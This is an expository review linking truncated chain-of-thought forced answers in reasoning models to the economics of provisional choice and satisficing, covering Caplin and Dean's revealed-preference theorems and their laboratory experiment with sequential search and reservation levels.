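# Forced Early Answers from Truncated Chains of Thought as Data on Provisional Choice

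## What it means to cut a model's reasoning and force an answer

A forced early answer is the answer a language model produces when a researcher cuts off its written reasoning partway through and makes it answer immediately. Researchers cut the same reasoning at several points to get a sequence of answers, starting with the one the model gives with no reasoning. Economists have collected similar data from people. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) paid students to keep their current favourite selected while they looked through a list of options, then used the changes of selection to study how people search and when they stop. Forced answers may let researchers study a language model in the same way, though this requires some assumptions that the human experiment did not need.

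### Language models, tokens and traces

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which may be common words, fragments of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and starts again from the longer text. It can select tokens partly by chance, so that a second run on the same question can produce different text, or always take the most probable token (greedy decoding). Either way, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text that precedes it. Every experiment with forced answers relies on this property, because it lets a researcher take half of an old output, change what follows and have the model continue from there.

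A reasoning model produces a long stretch of intermediate working, called the trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace ends at a special closing marker, and the response meant for the user follows. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made this type of model prominent, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. The developers of both models used reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful outputs.

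Traces vary greatly in length. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used an older kind of model that reasoned step by step only because the prompt asked it to, and its traces averaged four sentences. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) reports that the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B produces about 4,800 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems.

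A short trace from Lanham and colleagues shows what a cut removes. The model must work out what share of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. It restates the first fact, then the second, then multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and names the matching option. If a researcher cuts the trace after the second sentence, the prefix (the part kept) contains both facts but not the multiplication. If the model still picks 7.2% from that prefix, it either guessed correctly among the five options or did not need the written multiplication.

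To force an answer, the researcher closes the reasoning at the cut and asks for the result. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, append the closing marker and the words "Final answer:" to the truncated reasoning, and the model generates a few tokens. They work on a copy, so they can cut the unchanged original again elsewhere.

Their example uses the model Qwen3-32B and a schoolbook problem. Darrell's and Allen's ages stand in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162; how old will Allen be in ten years? Each of the 18 parts is nine years, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. The model produced a trace of 1,060 tokens. Three of the cuts gave these answers:

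| Reasoning tokens kept | Forced answer | Compared with the correct answer, 109 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | Allen's age today, without the ten years |
| 256 | 112 | three too high |
| 512 | 109 | correct |

Dong and colleagues report the forced answers from seven cuts of this trace: 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109, 109. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, call such an ordered list an answer trajectory. If each answer is scored 1 when it matches the final one and 0 otherwise, the list becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Averaging these scores at each step over many traces gives an answer-by-step curve. The curve doesn't show how individual traces changed, because a gradual rise can come from traces that each jump once, at different places, or from traces that waver back and forth most of the way.

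### Satisficing, and what a final choice hides

A car buyer can list requirements, say an automatic gearbox, a top safety rating and a price below $10,000, and then walk through the lot. The buyer stops at the first car that meets them all or, if none does, goes back to the best one seen. Dean (2017), in lecture slides also titled *Search and Satisficing*, uses this example to introduce satisficing, Herbert Simon's name for this kind of search. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon describes a decision maker who forms an idea of how good an option to aim for and takes the first one that is good enough. His earlier article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a house seller who sets an acceptance price, for instance $15,000, and may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives.

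The satisficing car buyer may miss the same model for $1,000 less a little further on. A maximizer would find it by inspecting every car and picking the best, but this would take a long afternoon. Simon thought that full comparison required more knowledge and calculation than people actually have. In his account, aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. In the simpler version that matters for the experiments, the searcher examines options one by one, always holds the best found so far (sequential search), and stops at the first option whose value reaches a fixed reservation level.

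Suppose the buyer chooses the ninth of forty cars. Either it was the best of the forty, or it was the first that was good enough and the buyer never looked at the other thirty-one. The purchase is consistent with both explanations, and an observer who does not know the order of inspection can explain any purchase by supposing that the buyer saw that car first and found it acceptable.

Dean imagines following a customer around a stereo shop and repeatedly asking which stereo they would pick if they had to choose now. The replies are provisional choices, and the record of how they change over time is choice process data. In *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, Caplin and Dean (2010) write the choice from a set *A* after *t* periods of thought as *C<sub>A</sub>(t)*. Ordinary choice data contain only the last choice in that sequence. A real customer might reply carelessly, so in the laboratory Caplin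 and colleagues paid subjects according to the option they had selected at a random moment they could not foresee. Leaving a worse option selected could therefore cost them money.

### The analogy

A model's forced answer at a cut corresponds to the option a person has selected at a random moment. Tokens of reasoning correspond to seconds of thought, and the marker that closes the reasoning corresponds to the button a subject presses to submit a final choice.

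A model is in one respect easier to study than a shopper, because forcing an answer from a copy doesn't change the original trace, whereas questioning a shopper every minute may change what the shopper does next. A researcher can also repeat the same cut. Nguyen and colleagues drew eight independent answers at each of their randomly placed cuts, which helps to distinguish a real change of answer from randomness in token sampling.

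The correspondence is weaker in other respects. The human subject always has an option selected on the screen, whether or not the clock stops then, and has a financial reason to keep it up to date, whereas a forced answer exists only because someone asked for it. In the ages problem, the model produced 99 from an empty prefix. Since 99 is Allen's present age, the model probably did most of the arithmetic when asked, and it would be odd to say that it already favoured 99 before then. Strictly, a forced answer shows what a model can produce from a prefix, and calling it a provisional choice adds an interpretation.

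The options also differ. Subjects in Caplin and colleagues' experiment chose among dollar amounts written as sums, so every option had a known value and the experimenters could tell an improvement from a mistake. The ages problem has no list of options, and only 109 is right, so 112 is worth no more than 119. Multiple-choice questions list options, but usually only one scores. A close copy of the human experiment would need tasks whose options have graded values.

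### Two questions for the curves

Researchers first want to know when the model's answer settles. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer when asked at a given point from whether its answer stays correct at every later point where the researchers ask. Brown and colleagues show a trace in which the model gave the correct answer before settling on it. The problem concerned a pie chart, and the correct answer was 107 degrees. The forced answer was 107 at 1,235 tokens and 106 at a later point, and every forced answer from 1,573 tokens onward was 107.

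Brown and colleagues count an answer, right or wrong, as stable if it agrees with every later one, because further reasoning that never changes the answer wastes tokens either way. That is sensible for their purpose, but it means that an answer's stability is not evidence that it is correct.

The other question is what a trajectory shows about how a model searches and when it stops. If a model went through candidate answers one by one, judged each accurately and always kept the best so far, it would have no reason to drop an answer and later return to it, as happened with 107. If it also satisficed, its trace should end soon after an acceptable answer appears. Yet in the ages problem the forced answer was right at 512 tokens, and the trace continued for about another 512. Dong and colleagues interpret the second half as confirmation of the answer. The simplest satisficing model does not include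 such checking, because in it a searcher knows an option's value on seeing it. The long second half could therefore be evidence against satisficing, or it could merely mean that evaluating an answer takes work.

### Two separate literatures

The earlier work was in economics. Caplin and colleagues published their experiment in the *American Economic Review* in 2011, building on Simon's idea and on a theory of choice process data by Caplin and Dean. They wanted to find out why people miss the best available option, and in particular whether those people had looked at it.

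Lanham and colleagues introduced the truncation test for language models in 2023 under the name "early answering". They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning could be treated as an explanation of its answer, as many people hoped, rather than to study provisional choice. The reasoning explains the answer only if it reflects how the answer came about, and a model might instead arrive at its answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. They cut each trace after every sentence and counted how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the whole trace. Frequent matches at early cuts suggest that the later sentences made no difference to the answer. How often this happened varied widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the conclusion can still describe it faithfully, which limits what they can infer from the matches.

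Since 2025, engineers have used the same operation to save computation. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes two methods from that year. Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for an intermediate answer at fixed intervals and ends the reasoning once consecutive answers agree. DEER prompts for an answer at turning points in the text, such as the word "Wait", and ends the reasoning when the model's confidence in its answer is high. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) appends the closing marker and measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, without generating a full answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, this reduced token use by 12–22% without harming accuracy.

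Brown and colleagues need forced answers only during training, to teach a model when to end its own reasoning. On MATH-500, their version of Qwen3-4B used 40% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Datta and colleagues combine the older interest with the newer one by using the 2023 procedure to ask at what stage the answer is fixed, then trying to stop the reasoning there.

None of this work needed the economics of search, and *Settle*, for one, cites nothing from it. No published study appears to have run Caplin, Dean and Martin's tests on truncated traces, though this is worth checking again before planning one. Existing data from the engineering work may not be enough for these tests. The training labels in *Settle*, for instance, record only whether a forced answer and all later ones agree with the last one. That is enough to teach a model when to stop, but it omits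 the order in which answers replaced one another, which the economists' test for sequential search requires.

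## The theory of provisional choice

The order in which provisional choices replace one another matters because a replacement reveals a preference, while a final choice may not. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, credits Block and Marschak with recognizing this problem in 1960. A person who sometimes picks *a* and sometimes *b* may have trouble telling them apart, or may see the difference clearly and like them about equally. Records of final choices don't distinguish between these causes, and Block and Marschak suggested that economists might need other kinds of data to do so.

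In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) developed a theory of data on provisional choices. They established exactly which records could come from sequential search, and which could come from sequential search with a reservation level. They acknowledge that Donald Campbell developed a theory of similar records in 1978.

### Menus and sequences

The theory starts with a finite set of options, *X*. A menu *A* is any selection of one or more of them. A choice process assigns to every menu a sequence of provisional choices, *C<sub>A</sub>(1)*, *C<sub>A</sub>(2)* and so on, one for each period of thought. The sequence is formally infinite, but a sequential searcher with finitely many options can switch only finitely many times. The entry that repeats after the last switch is the final choice. An entry may contain several options if the person finds them equally good.

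Three options can form seven menus and ten can form 1,023, so an experimenter will normally observe only part of a choice process. Here, *x*; *y* means that a person first holds *x*, then switches to *y* and keeps it.

### Alternative-based search

Caplin and Dean's name for sequential search is alternative-based search. It has two ingredients. A utility function *u* gives each option a fixed value, which is the same in every menu. A searched set *S<sub>A</sub>(t)* contains the options in *A* that the person has examined by time *t*, and it can grow but never shrink. At every moment the person holds the best option examined so far:

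*C<sub>A</sub>(t)* = the option or options in *S<sub>A</sub>(t)* with the highest *u*.

The researcher sees only the choices and has to work out whether some utility function and some searched sets could have produced them. The theory allows a good deal of freedom, because the person may go through each menu in a different order and may leave most of it unexamined. It is restrictive in assuming that the person judges an option correctly on examining it and never forgets it.

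In standard choice theory, someone who chooses *x* when *y* is on the menu shows that they consider *x* at least as good as *y*. This inference fails if they may have overlooked *y*. It is valid again when they switch from *y* to *x* because, as *Search, Satisficing, and Revealed Preference* (Caplin, 2010) explains, they must know that *y* is available, having held it earlier. So *x* is revealed preferred to *y* if, in some menu, the person holds *y* at one time and later holds *x* without *y*. If the person ever holds both at once, they are revealed to be indifferent between them.

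Caplin and Dean's theorem states that a choice process fits alternative-based search if and only if these two relations together have only weak cycles. A cycle is a chain of preferences and indifferences that leads from an option back to itself, and it is weak if every link is an indifference. The condition is necessary because a cycle containing a strict preference would require some option to have a higher utility than itself.

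For the other half, suppose that no such cycle exists. By a standard result, we can then assign each option a number so that the numbers match every revealed preference and indifference. Let the searched set at each moment be everything the person has held up to then. Whatever the person holds now has replaced, or tied with, everything else in that set, so it is the best in the set, as the model requires.

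This construction uses the smallest possible searched sets. The person may also have examined options worse than the one selected at the time, which would leave the record unchanged. Caplin and colleagues accept the limitation that their method identifies only those examined options that the person selected at some point. A record with many switches constrains the utility function more than a record with few. If the person never switches in any menu, the model fits automatically.

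### Patterns that contradict sequential search

Caplin and Dean list four records that no sequential searcher could produce.

| Menu and recorded choices | Contradiction |
|---|---|
| {*x*, *y*}: *x*; *y*; *x* | *y* replaces *x*, then *x* replaces *y* |
| {*x*, *y*}: *x*; both; *y* | *x* and *y* are equally good, then *y* replaces *x* |
| {*x*, *y*}: *y*; *x* <br> {*x*, *y*, *z*}: *x*; *y* | *x* replaces *y* in the small menu, *y* replaces *x* in the larger one |
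| {*x*, *y*}: *y*; *x* <br> {*y*, *z*}: *z*; *y* <br> {*x*, *z*}: *x*; *z* | *x* is better than *y*, *y* than *z*, and *z* than *x* |

Observing the pattern *x*; *y*; *x* requires only one menu. A person who switches from *x* to *y* has examined both options and found *y* better. Both stay in the searched set from then on, so the person can later hold *y*, or something better than *y*, but never *x*. Choosing other options in between does not make a return to *x* possible. In *x*; *y*; *z*; *x*, the option *z* is better than *y*, which is better than *x*, so *x* cannot replace *z*.

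For a single menu in which the person always holds exactly one option, the theorem therefore requires only that a dropped option never return. The pie-chart problem violates this condition because 107 returned after being dropped. If no option returns, the researcher can rank the options by the order in which the person held them, and the model fits.

When a person returns to an earlier option, some assumption is wrong, but the return doesn't show which one. The person may have overestimated *y* and then noticed the mistake, may have changed preferences, or may have clicked at random.

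The test is stricter if the researcher knows what each option is worth. When the options are amounts of money, Caplin and colleagues require each selection to be worth at least as much as every earlier one, so a single switch from $8 to $6 breaks the condition. If the values are unknown, a single switch never contradicts the theory, because the person may like the new option better.

### Reservation-based search

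Alternative-based search leaves open when the person stops. Reservation-based search, which is Caplin and Dean's formal version of satisficing, adds a reservation level *ρ* and these conditions:

- If no option in the menu has a utility of at least *ρ*, the person eventually examines the whole menu.
- If the menu does contain such an option, the person eventually finds one, and the searched set stops growing at that moment.

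Why would anyone keep to one fixed level? Dean derives it from the cost of looking. Suppose that each inspection costs *k*, that the person knows how values are distributed, and that earlier options remain available. The best value so far is *ū*. Another look brings a gain of *u* − *ū* if the new option is better and nothing if it is worse, so it pays as long as

*k* ≤ ∫<sub>*ū*</sub><sup>∞</sup> (*u* − *ū*) *f*(*u*) d*u*,

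where *f* is the distribution of values. The right-hand side is the expected gain. It falls as *ū* rises, and the reservation level is the point where it equals *k*. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the expected gain is (10 − *ū*)²/20. An inspection cost of 0.2 then gives a reservation level of 8, and a cost of 0.8 gives a level of 6.

The number of remaining options does not appear in the formula, so the optimal level is the same for ten options as for forty. Someone below the level can always look at one more option and then stop, which makes continuing worthwhile however many are left. Someone above it would stop after the next look anyway, and the expected gain from that look is too small to justify it. This result assumes that the person does not learn about the distribution while searching.

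When the values are known, a researcher can work out limits on the reservation level from a record. Dean gives students several such records to check. In one, the menu is {2, 4, 6, 10} and the person holds 2, then 4, then 6, and stops. The level must be above 4, because the person kept searching after 4, and no higher than 6, because the person stopped without finding the 10. In another, the menu is {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} and the person holds 2, 6, 8 and then 10, so the level is above 8. Each record on its own fits satisficing, but no single reservation level fits both.

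### What non-terminal options add

When the options' values are unknown, the researcher must infer which options are below the reservation level. Any option that the person held and then replaced must be below it, because the person kept searching after finding that option. Caplin and Dean call such an option non-terminal.

The inference extends to options that the person never held. Suppose *y* is non-terminal, but the person still ends with *y* in a menu that also contains *w*. If *w* had reached the reservation level, the person would have kept searching until they found *w* or another option that was good enough, and would not have ended with *y*. So *w* is also below the reservation level. Caplin and Dean call all these options, including the non-terminal ones, indirectly non-terminal.

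Final choices now reveal preferences in some menus. Suppose a person ends with *x* and not *y*, and at least one of the two is indirectly non-terminal. If *x* falls short of the reservation level, so does everything else on the menu, and the person must have examined every option and rejected *y*. If *x* reaches the level, *y* must fall short of it, so *x* is better. In both cases the researcher can conclude that the person prefers *x* to *y*.

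Caplin and Dean add these preferences to the ones that replacements reveal. In their second theorem, which has the same form as their first, they prove that a choice process fits reservation-based search if and only if the enlarged preference relation and revealed indifference together have only weak cycles.

The following record passes the test for alternative-based search and fails the test for reservation-based search:

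| Menu | Recorded choices |
|---|---|
| {*x*, *y*} | *x*; *y* |
| {*x*, *z*} | *x* |
| {*y*, *z*} | *z* |

The record contains only one switch, which reveals that *y* is better than *x*. A sequential searcher could produce this record by never looking at *z* in the second menu or at *y* in the third.

A satisficer could not make these choices. The switch in {*x*, *y*} shows that *x* falls short of the reservation level. The person ends with *x* in {*x*, *z*}, so *z* must also fall short, and the person must have examined it and found it worse than *x*. In {*y*, *z*} the person ends with *z*. Since *z* falls short, the person must have examined *y* and found it worse than *z*. So *y* is better than *x*, *x* is better than *z*, and *z* is better than *y*, which is a cycle of strict preferences.

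### Why final choices cannot test either model

Caplin and Dean show that satisficing can fit any data that record only the final choice from each menu, without the provisional choices. It is enough to assume that every option has a positive value, that the reservation level is zero, and that the person examined the chosen option first. Alternative-based search can also fit any such data, if the searched set is assumed to contain only the chosen option.

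Even a person who chooses *x* over *y* from one menu and *y* over *x* from another does not contradict the theory. *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) points out that the person may have failed to see *x* the second time. Data on provisional choices can rule out this explanation. A person with a reservation level of zero would never switch from one examined option to another, so a single such switch rules out a reservation level of zero.

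The argument relies on a search order that can differ from menu to menu. Caplin and colleagues note that satisficing with a fixed order does have testable implications for final choices, but Dean explains that maximizing has the same ones. Suppose that a person always looks at *a*, then *b*, then *c*, and that only *a* and *c* are good enough. This person takes *a* whenever it is available and *c* from {*b*, *c*}. Someone who examined every menu completely and ranked *a* above *c* above *b* would make the same choices. Final choices could therefore refute satisficing with a fixed order if they were inconsistent, but they could not favour it over maximizing.

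A researcher who knows where the search began can infer a little more. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2013), in *Choice by iterative search*, study people with a known starting point, such as a default option or their last purchase. If a person starts from *y* and ends with *x*, they have considered both and must prefer *x*. The starting point and final choice are close to a choice process with only two entries, and they reveal little about the route between them. In the most general version of the model, a search in many stages looks the same as a search in one stage.

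### Random search orders

A person may also search the same menu in different orders on different occasions. Caplin and Dean therefore developed a stochastic version of both models, in which each menu has a probability distribution over sequences of choices instead of a single sequence. Preferences stay fixed, and only the search order varies.

This alone can produce behaviour that might look like unstable preferences. A satisficer will choose different good-enough options on different days. Moving an option up the screen can change the choice by changing what the person sees first, and people may favour the status quo just because they tend to look at it early. Repeated records of provisional choices can help separate random search from changing preferences. If preferences are fixed and *y* replaces *x* on one occasion, *y* need not appear on every other occasion, but *x* must never replace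 *y*.

*Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) considers data on repeated final choices alone, which show how often a person chooses each option from each menu. Satisficing fits any such frequencies if the search order is unrestricted, because the researcher can treat every option as good enough and suppose that the person looks at each one first exactly as often as the person chooses it.

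The model becomes testable if we add the restriction that every option on a menu has some chance of being examined first. The person must then sometimes choose each good-enough option from every menu that contains it. Without exact ties in value, chance can affect the choice only among good-enough options. Suppose that someone always chooses *a* over *b*, but chooses *b* over *c* only half the time. Because the choice between *b* and *c* varies, both must be good enough. The person should then sometimes choose *b* over *a* but never does, so this record refutes the restricted model. If the person sometimes chooses every option from every menu, however, the restricted model fits whatever the frequencies are.

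### Data on what people looked at

A researcher can also record which options a person examined, and in what order, instead of asking for provisional choices. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives the prediction that a satisficer should choose the last option examined, unless the search covered the whole menu. He also predicts that a person should be more likely to stop as the best option found so far improves, because a better option is more likely to exceed the reservation level.

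Suppose a shopper visits three of four shops and goes back to buy at the second. This contradicts satisficing, because the shopper would have bought at the second shop without visiting the third if its offer was good enough, and would have gone on to the fourth if it was not. The behavior is consistent with alternative-based search if the second shop had the best offer of the three. A record of the shopper's provisional choices would show the second shop's offer from the second visit onward, and the third visit would not change it.

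A rival model is fixed-sample search, in which people decide beforehand how many options to examine and then take the best. The last option has no special status, and a good early find does not shorten the search. De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing*, compared the two models using records of online shopping. They rejected sequential search with a known price distribution because it did not fit how shoppers returned to earlier shops, and because the prices shoppers had seen did not affect whether they kept searching. Fixed-sample search described the behaviour better.

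Dean presents similar results for book purchases, using data from 152,000 web users, with booksellers grouped into four stores. Buyers chose the cheapest store in 63% of cases. On average, they paid $1.99 more than the lowest price among the stores they had visited. If price were all that mattered, this would contradict both alternative-based search and satisficing.

That condition is doubtful. The analysis treats a book as the same product at every store, so a buyer who preferred one store's delivery or already had an account there would appear to have made a mistake. Dean also inferred the prices at the other stores from recent purchases, and cautions that the data have little power to distinguish the models. Shoppers may also have visited a web page without understanding what was on it. A provisional choice has an advantage here because it records when an option changed the person's judgement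 of what was best.

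## The laboratory experiment with human subjects

To record such changes of judgement, an experimenter needs to know the value of each option, while the subject has to work it out. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, says that the ranking of the options must be clear to the researcher and that subjects must still make mistakes. The dollar sums that Caplin and colleagues used met both requirements. An option might read "four plus eight minus four", and a subject paid according to that option received $8. The subjects, undergraduates at New York University, almost never went wrong when the options were plain numbers, so the experimenters wrote the sums in words.

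### Menus, money and a hidden moment

Each menu contained 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option was a sum with either three or seven additions and subtractions, for six treatments in all. The experimenters drew the options' values from an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.25, cut off at $35, and showed the subjects a graph of the distribution. The average option was worth about $4, and roughly one in twelve was worth more than $10. Neither the first number in a sum nor the largest was correlated with the total, so subjects could not judge an option at a glance.

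Each round began with the worst option on the menu, worth $0, already selected. Subjects could change their selection at any time and as often as they liked. After the round, the computer revealed a random moment within the 120 seconds, and the option selected at that moment counted as the subject's choice. A subject who finished early could press a submit button, which had the same effect as leaving the selection unchanged until the end. Each subject received the value of two such choices and a $10 fee for turning up.

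Suppose a subject has selected a $6 option and has just worked out that another is worth $11. The subject does best to switch at once, whatever they plan to do next. If the payment moment falls in the next second, they earn $5 more by having switched, and if it falls later, they lose nothing because they can always change again.

The rule rewards holding the option with the highest expected value, even if the subject has not examined it. A blind click on an unexamined option is worth $4 on average, so it beats any option worth less than that, including the $0 starting option. Caplin and colleagues' model assumes that subjects do not click blindly. Most subjects seem to have used the screen as intended. In a survey afterwards, 58 of 76 said that they had always kept their preferred option selected, and others gave less direct answers that suggest the same.

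The random moment came from a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5, which favours early times and so encourages subjects to start recording their preferences early. If the distribution covers exactly 120 seconds, half of the draws fall within the first 32 seconds.

The 76 subjects faced 1,066 menus in total. Caplin and colleagues excluded the 94 rounds in which the subject never pressed submit, since those subjects may still have been searching. In the remaining rounds, subjects missed the best option 11% of the time when the menu had ten short sums and 81% of the time when it had forty long ones. With forty long sums, their final choices were worth $8.30 less on average than the best option.

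The record of selections can help explain these misses only if people change their selections. In 67% of rounds, the subject switched at least once after leaving the $0 option, and the average was 1.4 such switches.

### Did each switch improve the selection?

When the options are amounts of money, a sequential searcher's selections never fall in value. Few people satisfy this improvement condition perfectly over many rounds, so Caplin and colleagues measured how close each subject came, using an index that Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985. The index is the largest share of a subject's observations that can be kept without violating the condition. If someone selects options worth $5, $12, $9 and $15, removing either the $12 or the $9 leaves a rising sequence, so the index is three quarters.

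Almost 70% of subjects scored above 0.9, and over 40% scored above 0.95. But a person who hardly ever switches gets a high score almost automatically, so the experimenters simulated 1,000 records of random selections for each subject, with the same number of observations in each round. They classified a subject as a sequential searcher if the subject's index exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulated indices. By this standard, 68 of the 76 subjects searched sequentially.

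The index counts a fall from $5 to $4 the same as a fall from $12 to $4. When Caplin and colleagues instead measured how many dollars they would have to adjust a subject's record by, 62 subjects passed. So subjects who switched to something worse sometimes made a large mistake.

Menu size barely affected the index. With three operations, the index was 0.97 for ten options and 0.95 for forty, while the share of rounds in which subjects chose the best option fell from 89% to 67%. With seven operations, the index was 0.84 and 0.86, while that share fell from 54% to 23%. Subjects probably chose the best option less often because they left more of the larger menus unexamined. If they had become worse at comparing options, the index should have fallen too. Longer sums did lower the index, which suggests that arithmetic errors played some part there.

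### Estimating the reservation level

Caplin and colleagues next asked whether subjects stopped at a particular value. They treated every selection as a decision either to stop or to continue, and assumed that all subjects in a treatment shared one reservation level, *v̄*. To allow for inconsistency, they added random noise *ε*, drawn afresh at each decision from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1. A person holding an option worth *v* stops if *v* ≥ *v̄* + *ε*, so the probability of stopping is

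Pr(stop) = Φ(*v* − *v̄*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a probit model, and the estimate of *v̄* is the value that makes the observed decisions most probable. At a level of $9.54, a person holding $9.54 stops half the time, a person holding $10.54 stops 84% of the time, and a person holding $8.54 stops 16% of the time.

A later switch proves that the subject kept looking. Without one, the subject may have stopped, run out of time, or kept looking while already holding the best option on the menu. The experimenters therefore coded a decision as a stop only if the subject made no further selection, pressed submit, and held something other than the best option.

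This coding is careful, but it discards most endings in the easy treatments. With ten short sums, subjects missed the best option in about 11% of 123 rounds, so at most about 14 rounds can include a stop usable for that estimate.

The table below gives the estimates for the 68 sequential searchers. Its last column shows the share of decisions in which subjects continued below the estimated level or stopped above it.

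| Operations per option | Options in menu | Estimated reservation level | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | $9.54 | 90% |
| 3 | 20 | $11.18 | 87% |
| 3 | 40 | $15.54 | 82% |
| 7 | 10 | $6.36 | 81% |
| 7 | 20 | $9.95 | 78% |
| 7 | 40 | $10.84 | 78% |

Overall, the rule fits about 86% of decisions with short sums and 78% with long ones. Caplin and colleagues compare this with 50% for someone who stops or continues at random. That baseline is low, because always predicting the more common decision, regardless of the values, would be right at least half the time. Most subjects fitted the rule in over 75% of their decisions, but six fitted it in fewer than half. Leaving those six out raised the estimates slightly, by $0.77 at most.

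The levels fall when the sums get longer, as the theory of optimal search predicts when options take more effort to inspect. They also rise with the size of the menu, which the theory does not predict.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may search too much in large menus, perhaps because they expect to regret a poor choice more when they had more options. Alternatively, subjects may have followed a habit from everyday life. A shopper who doesn't know what a large shop offers learns something by looking further, but these subjects already knew the distribution of values. Even with the higher levels, subjects lost more in larger menus.

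### Stopping by the clock, and faulty arithmetic

People who found a good option immediately stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. If people had searched for a fixed time and then taken the best option found, those who found a good one immediately should have kept looking for about as long as everyone else. Caplin and colleagues found no cut-off time that generally separated continuing from stopping as the reservation levels did.

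A more serious rival explanation is that subjects examined every option and miscalculated. Caplin and colleagues modelled a person who sees each option's value with an independent random error and picks the option that looks best. They let the typical size of the error differ between treatments and chose the sizes that best predicted subjects' final choices.

The model required very large errors. With forty short sums, their standard deviation was about $3.50, although the average option was worth only $4. Even so, the model predicted too few mistakes. With forty long sums, it predicted that subjects would miss the best option 44% of the time and lose $2.48 on average, but they actually missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30.

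The provisional choices are separate evidence against the model. People who misjudged values this badly would often replace a good option with a worse one. In all six treatments, a smaller share of switches were improvements in simulations with the estimated errors than among real subjects, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

This rejects full search with errors as the whole explanation. People may still examine only part of the menu and also miscalculate occasionally, and the lower index for long sums makes this combination plausible.

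### Where people looked first

Later selections tended to be further down the screen. Caplin and colleagues compared each subject's order of selections with random orders, and classified 53% as searching from top to bottom. The lower the best option was on the screen, the less likely these subjects were to find it. The option's position made no significant difference for the other subjects.

A selection reveals more than usual if the person reads from top to bottom. Someone who selects the tenth option must already have examined the nine above it, so it should be worth more than any of them. The top-to-bottom searchers met this stricter condition in about 92% of cases with short sums, but in only about 58% with long sums. With long sums, they may have skipped the options that looked laborious, or started a sum and given up.

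The experimenters gave another 21 subjects menus of twenty sums, which ranged from one operation to nine. Subjects tended to work down the list and to go from simple sums to complex ones. Eight showed both tendencies clearly, six only worked downwards, and three only went from simple to complex. Caplin and Dean report that people who worked downwards were more likely to miss a short, valuable sum at the bottom of the list, while people who started with simple sums were more likely to miss a long, valuable one near the top.

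### How the payment rule changes the incentive to search

The payment rule that reveals provisional choices also gives subjects less reason to keep searching than they would have in an ordinary choice, where a better option counts whenever they find it. After 60 seconds the payment moment has probably passed, and if it has, finding a better option earns them nothing.

Caplin and colleagues include this in a model of optimal search. Examining an option costs *κ* per period in mental effort, and each period of examination reveals the option's value with probability *q*, so evaluating one option costs *κ*/*q* on average. *J*(*t*) is the probability that search from time *t* onwards can still affect the payment. The reservation level at time *t*, written *u<sub>R</sub>*(*t*), is the solution to

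∫<sub>*u<sub>R</sub>*(*t*)</sub><sup>∞</sup> (*z* − *u<sub>R</sub>*(*t*)) d*F*(*z*) = *κ* / (*q J*(*t*)),

where *F* is the distribution of values. The left-hand side is the expected gain from evaluating one more option, as in Dean's formula. The right-hand side is the cost of doing so, divided by the probability that the gain will count. In an ordinary choice *J* is always 1, so the level is constant. Under the hidden payment moment *J* falls as time passes, and the level falls with it.

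The size of the effect is easy to calculate if we ignore the $35 cut-off. For an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.25, the expected gain above a level *u* is 4*e*<sup>−*u*/4</sup>. Let the effective search cost *κ*/*q* be $0.40. Then

4*e*<sup>−*u*/4</sup> = 0.4 / *J*, which gives *u* = 4 ln(10*J*).

The reservation level is about $9.20 when *J* is 1 and about $6.40 when *J* has fallen to 0.5. A person holding an $8 option should therefore keep searching at the start of the round and stop once the payment moment has probably passed. Each further halving of *J* lowers the level by $2.77, and when *J* reaches 0.1, no further search is worth its cost.

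### Comparison with ordinary choice

To find out how much the payment rule changed behaviour, Caplin and colleagues gave the same sets of values to 22 other students, who made 657 choices. These students had no time limit and were paid only for their final selections. They could still click on options before making a final selection, and often did, perhaps because marking the best option so far helped them remember it.

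The unpaid clicks were at least as orderly as the paid ones, violating the improvement condition in 8% of rounds, compared with 10% when the payment moment was hidden. A reservation level also described the unpaid clicks reasonably well, although it fitted only 73–74% of decisions when the sums were long.

The next table compares the two experiments. Its reservation levels differ a little from those above because this analysis leaves out subjects who never switched or whose decisions did not fit a reservation rule.

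| Operations | Options | Missed the best: hidden moment | Missed the best: ordinary choice | Reservation level: hidden moment | Reservation level: ordinary choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 11.4% | 6.8% | $10.17 | $10.05 |
| 3 | 20 | 26.0% | 22.0% | $11.22 | $11.73 |
| 3 | 40 | 38.0% | 28.8% | $15.15 | $16.38 |
| 7 | 10 | 46.5% | 23.6% | $6.34 | $8.41 |
| 7 | 20 | 58.7% | 56.1% | $8.92 | $8.39 |
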